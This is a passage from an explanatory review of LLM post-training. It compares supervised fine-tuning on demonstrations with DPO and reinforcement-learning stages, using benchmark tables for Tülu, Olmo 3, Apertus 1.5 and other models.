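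The web is a cheaper source of human-written answers. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write an instruction for each of many web documents, using the document as the answer. They then had the model pick the best pairs, trained on those, and repeated the process. The resulting LLaMA model beat every other LLaMA model on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, excluding those trained on a stronger model's answers. That is a good result for human text, but the excluded models include Vicuna and most related models.

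The best test of human demonstrations is still Ouyang's SFT model, which was never open. Repeating the test today would be difficult. People had already posted so many of ChatGPT's answers online that Gudibande and colleagues could collect their data for free. The web text used to train more recent base models probably includes many such answers, so these models may already have some of the preferences ChatGPT learned through RLHF before fine-tuning starts.

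### The best supervised-only models

Whatever its source, a preference that demonstrations carry can take a model a long way. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 326,154 examples, more than a third of them from ShareGPT and many others from GPT-4. Meta had started from the same base model and trained its chat version with more than a million human comparisons. At 70 billion parameters, the two compare as follows:

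| Test | Tülu 2 (SFT only) | Llama-2-chat (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 67.3 | 60.9 |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning puzzles | 68.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval, chat | 86.6 | 94.5 |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The maths comparison isn't quite fair, because Tülu 2's data drew on a collection that contains GSM8K's training problems. Still, the SFT model was ahead on everything except chat and toxicity, which Meta's preference comparisons were meant to improve. It also beat the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval, 86.6 to 83.6, but scored below it on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations.

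The choice of demonstrations mattered most for small models. The new mixture was a third smaller than the data for the first Tülu and added examples from sources including WizardLM, Orca and LIMA. It raised the average score by 13% at 7 billion parameters but by only 1% at 70 billion. Chat scores rose at every size, while maths scores fell, probably because the new mixture had fewer examples of step-by-step reasoning.

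*Magpie* (2024) generated training examples without human-written prompts. The method gives an already tuned chat model the opening of a conversation with the user's message left blank, and the model fills in a plausible request and then answers it. SFT on no more than 400,000 of these examples produced models that beat the official versions, whose developers had used both SFT and preference training on more than 10 million examples. The models did worse on reasoning tests because few of the examples involved reasoning, and adding a set of reasoning examples helped a good deal. This is one of the strongest results for SFT on demonstrations alone, but the model that wrote them had been through preference training, so the result, like Vicuna's, is evidence about training on comparisons.

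Reasoning models show a similar pattern in coverage. *Olmo 3* compared OpenThinker3 7B, from the OpenThoughts project, with the SFT version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Both had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations, though they started from different base models. They were almost level on MATH, at 94.5 and 94.4, but OpenThinker3 scored 51.7 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit constraints, against 77.9 for the Olmo model. OpenThinker3 also scored lower in chat (24.0 against 43.9) and safety (31.6 against 65.8).

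The Allen Institute's tests of individual datasets suggest that most of this gap came from the data. The researchers began with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 of another kind. Adding everyday conversations raised the chat score from 19.0 to 38.5, and adding prompts with explicit constraints raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4. The first model's low IFEval score doesn't show that SFT is bad at teaching instruction following, because the demonstrations had left it out.

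### What a preference stage added

Some developers publish one model's scores after each stage of training, which lets readers compare the stages with the base model and demonstrations held fixed. Most of these pipelines follow *Zephyr* (2023), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SFT on model-written conversations and then with DPO on answers ranked by an AI judge.

In one example of this change from *Zephyr*, a user asks the model to roast them. After SFT, the model writes a roast that says their taste in music is terrible and their burnt chicken was disgusting. After DPO, it writes cheerful constructive criticism and recommends active listening, which is more polite but isn't what the user asked for.

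Ivison and colleagues used the same preference data and settings for Tülu 2. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) instead had an AI judge compare the SFT model's answers with those of other models. Most of Olmo 3's preference pairs contrast an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which doesn't.

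Each cell in the table shows the score after SFT and then after DPO. AlpacaEval measures chat, IFEval measures constraints and MMLU measures knowledge. The maths score is from GSM8K for Tülu 2 and MATH for the rest. The safety score is the share of non-toxic answers on ToxiGen for Tülu 2, and an average of several tests for the rest. Higher scores are better. The tests differ in version and settings, so scores are only comparable within a cell.

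| Model | Chat | Constraints | Knowledge | Maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 73.9, 85.1 | not tested | 50.4, 50.7 | 34.0, 34.5 | 93.0, 99.5 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 86.6, 95.1 | not tested | 67.3, 67.8 | 73.0, 71.5 | 99.5, 99.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4, 49.8 | 82.4, 85.0 | 84.4, 86.6 | 63.4, 59.9 | 87.7, 85.5 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 21.8, 43.3 | 81.7, 82.0 | 67.1, 69.1 | 65.1, 79.6 | 89.5, 89.9 |
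| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2, 69.7 | 87.7, 87.3 | 79.0, 81.9 | 74.4, 86.6 | 92.1, 88.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9, 50.6 | 77.9, 75.9 | 74.9, 74.8 | 94.4, 92.4 | 65.8, 67.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.1, 78.6 | 83.9, 80.6 | 85.3, 85.2 | 95.6, 95.9 | 64.8, 65.3 |

Chat is the only skill that improved in every row, by between 7 and 28 points. It is also the one skill scored by an AI judge, and AI judges ranked the answers in the Tülu preference data, so some of the gain may arise because AI judges favor similar answers. The 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model gives some reason for caution, because DPO raised its AlpacaEval score by 11 points and made its answers 15% longer but left its MT-Bench score almost unchanged (6.30 before, 6.27 after). The larger Tülu 2 models did improve on MT-Bench. The chat scores for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are already corrected for length, and their gains are mostly bigger.

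DPO did little to improve how well models followed explicit constraints. Repeated runs of IFEval on one model vary by almost a point, so a two-point change between single runs could easily be chance. The large gains came in the next stage, where reinforcement learning rewarded the model for obeying each constraint, as checked by a program. This stage raised Olmo 3 Think 32B's IFEval score from 80.6 to 89.0, and a longer run raised it to 93.8. On IFBench, a harder test of constraints the model had not seen in training, its score rose from 34.4 to 68.1.

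Knowledge scores barely changed for Tülu 2 and Olmo 3 Think and rose by two or three points for the other models. This is roughly what supporters of LIMA would expect.

On MATH, DPO raised the Instruct models' scores by 12 to 15 points, barely changed the Think models' scores, and lowered Tülu 3's by 3.5 points. The Think models had already learned from long worked solutions and had little left to gain on this test, though DPO still raised their scores by 2 to 5 points on AIME, a harder competition. Better demonstrations could also help more than extra training stages. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 95.6 on MATH after SFT alone, while the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 93.4 after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think model also writes much more before it answers, so it costs more to run.

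Two of the larger models, Tülu 3 405B and Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, became less safe in the training after SFT. Where safety did improve, the demonstrations seem to have mattered as much as the comparisons. Tülu 2 7B gave toxic answers to 7% of ToxiGen's prompts after SFT and 0.5% after DPO. Zephyr had a different base model and different demonstrations, and after training on the same preference data it still gave toxic answers to 64% of the prompts.

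The table omits some of DPO's losses. DPO lowered Tülu 2 70B's score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, from 53.6 to 35.8. The test measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so longer answers may account for part of the drop. DPO raised the average score across all seven of Ivison's tests by 1.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.1 at 13 billion, but lowered it by 1.7 at 70 billion.

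A developer who cared only about benchmark scores might reasonably have stopped after SFT. At that point, Tülu 3 405B averaged 77.5, compared with 79.0 for Meta's finished version of the same base model. DPO raised Tülu's average to 79.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 80.7.

None of these preference stages depended on people comparing answers, so the table measures what preference training adds but provides little evidence about human judgment. The SFT scores also partly reflect earlier selection of the demonstrations. For Olmo 3 Think, programs tested many of the coding and instruction-following demonstrations, and the developers kept only those that passed.

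#### The same answers used for SFT and for DPO

The Allen Institute ran one experiment that bears directly on what comparisons contribute. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had finished SFT, along with a set of answers from Qwen3 32B. They used these answers first as ordinary demonstrations, and then as the preferred answers in DPO, with answers to the same prompts from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. The averages over ten tests were:

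| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT model, no further training | 70.3 |
| More SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 |
| DPO, preferring Qwen3 32B's answers to Qwen3 0.6B's | 72.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the better answers made the model worse on every test, while training it to prefer those answers to bad ones improved it overall, most of all in maths and coding. However, its IFEval score fell by more with preference training than with SFT.

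The report suggests that Qwen3 32B's answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. That is possible, but Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2 on these tests, well above its student, so its answers can't have been bad. The DPO update offers a further explanation. Leaving aside a positive factor that sets its size, it moves the parameters along

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

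SFT on the preferred answer uses only the first term. The two Qwen models belong to one family and probably share many habits of wording and layout, and SFT copies all of these. In DPO, features that the two answers share pull the parameters in similar directions, so their effects largely cancel when the second term is subtracted. This leaves the differences between the large model and the small one, including the large model's better reasoning.

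This is good evidence that a model can learn something from the contrast between a better and a worse answer that it can't learn from the better answer alone. The better answer was simply the one from the larger model, so neither the skill of human judges nor on-policy feedback can explain the gain. However, DPO also penalises movement away from the starting model and normally uses a very low learning rate, so some of the damage from SFT may have come from moving the model further.

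Reinforcement learning also reached a higher score when it started from a preference-trained model than from the SFT model. In single runs on a similar set of tests, the SFT model averaged 70.1. Reinforcement learning alone raised that to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1.

### Open models of 2026

Developers of open models now release more of the stages in between. *Represented but misread* lists Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 as models with a public checkpoint after each one. Apertus 1.5, a fully open Swiss model, is useful because its developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, which separates the effects of the two. These are scores from *Apertus 1.5* (2026) for the version with 70 billion parameters, with its reasoning mode off:

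| Test | SFT | After reinforcement learning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval) | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Constraints (IFEval) | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 75.1 | 72.0 | 77.2 |
| Maths (MATH) | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| Safety (ToxiGen) | 77.7 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
| Average of 37 tests used in development | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of 6 held-out tests | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

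The pattern from Tülu and Olmo holds with the two training stages in reverse order. Reinforcement learning made the model better at following constraints but barely changed its chat score, while DPO more than doubled the chat score and didn't affect how well the model followed constraints.

The last two rows are a reason to treat all such figures with caution. DPO added 5.9 points on the tests monitored during development and 0.7 on the held-out tests. This is partly because the held-out tests cover knowledge, maths and reasoning in several languages, and leave out chat and safety, where DPO helps most. But the gap also appears within maths. DPO left the GSM8K score unchanged and lowered the score on GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of the same test, from 87.1 to 83.3. With reasoning mode on, the held-out gain was larger, at 2.9 points, against 6.6 on the development tests.

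*EngGPT2* (2026) reports a larger effect on reasoning. SFT raised the model's score on the 2026 AIME from 47% to 53%, and a preference stage using APO, a relative of DPO, raised it to 70%. AIME has only 30 problems, so these scores represent 14, 16 and 21 correct answers, and a few lucky answers would noticeably change the gains. On MMLU-Pro, SFT added 0.3 points and APO added 6.6, a difference that is harder to attribute to luck.

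Some new models are still released without a preference or reinforcement-learning stage of their own. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models, and the 32- and 36-billion-parameter versions had SFT but no reinforcement learning. Three others had reinforcement learning before SFT, so the order of the stages is no longer fixed. One of Olmo 3's experimental lines skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

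The K2-Horizon demonstrations came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models that had presumably been through reinforcement learning themselves. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful answers from a project's early reinforcement-learning runs to the SFT data for its next version. Fine-tuning on such answers uses the same loss that Ouyang's team applied to contractors' answers in 2022, but the demonstrations may already contain much of what reinforcement learning would otherwise have to teach.
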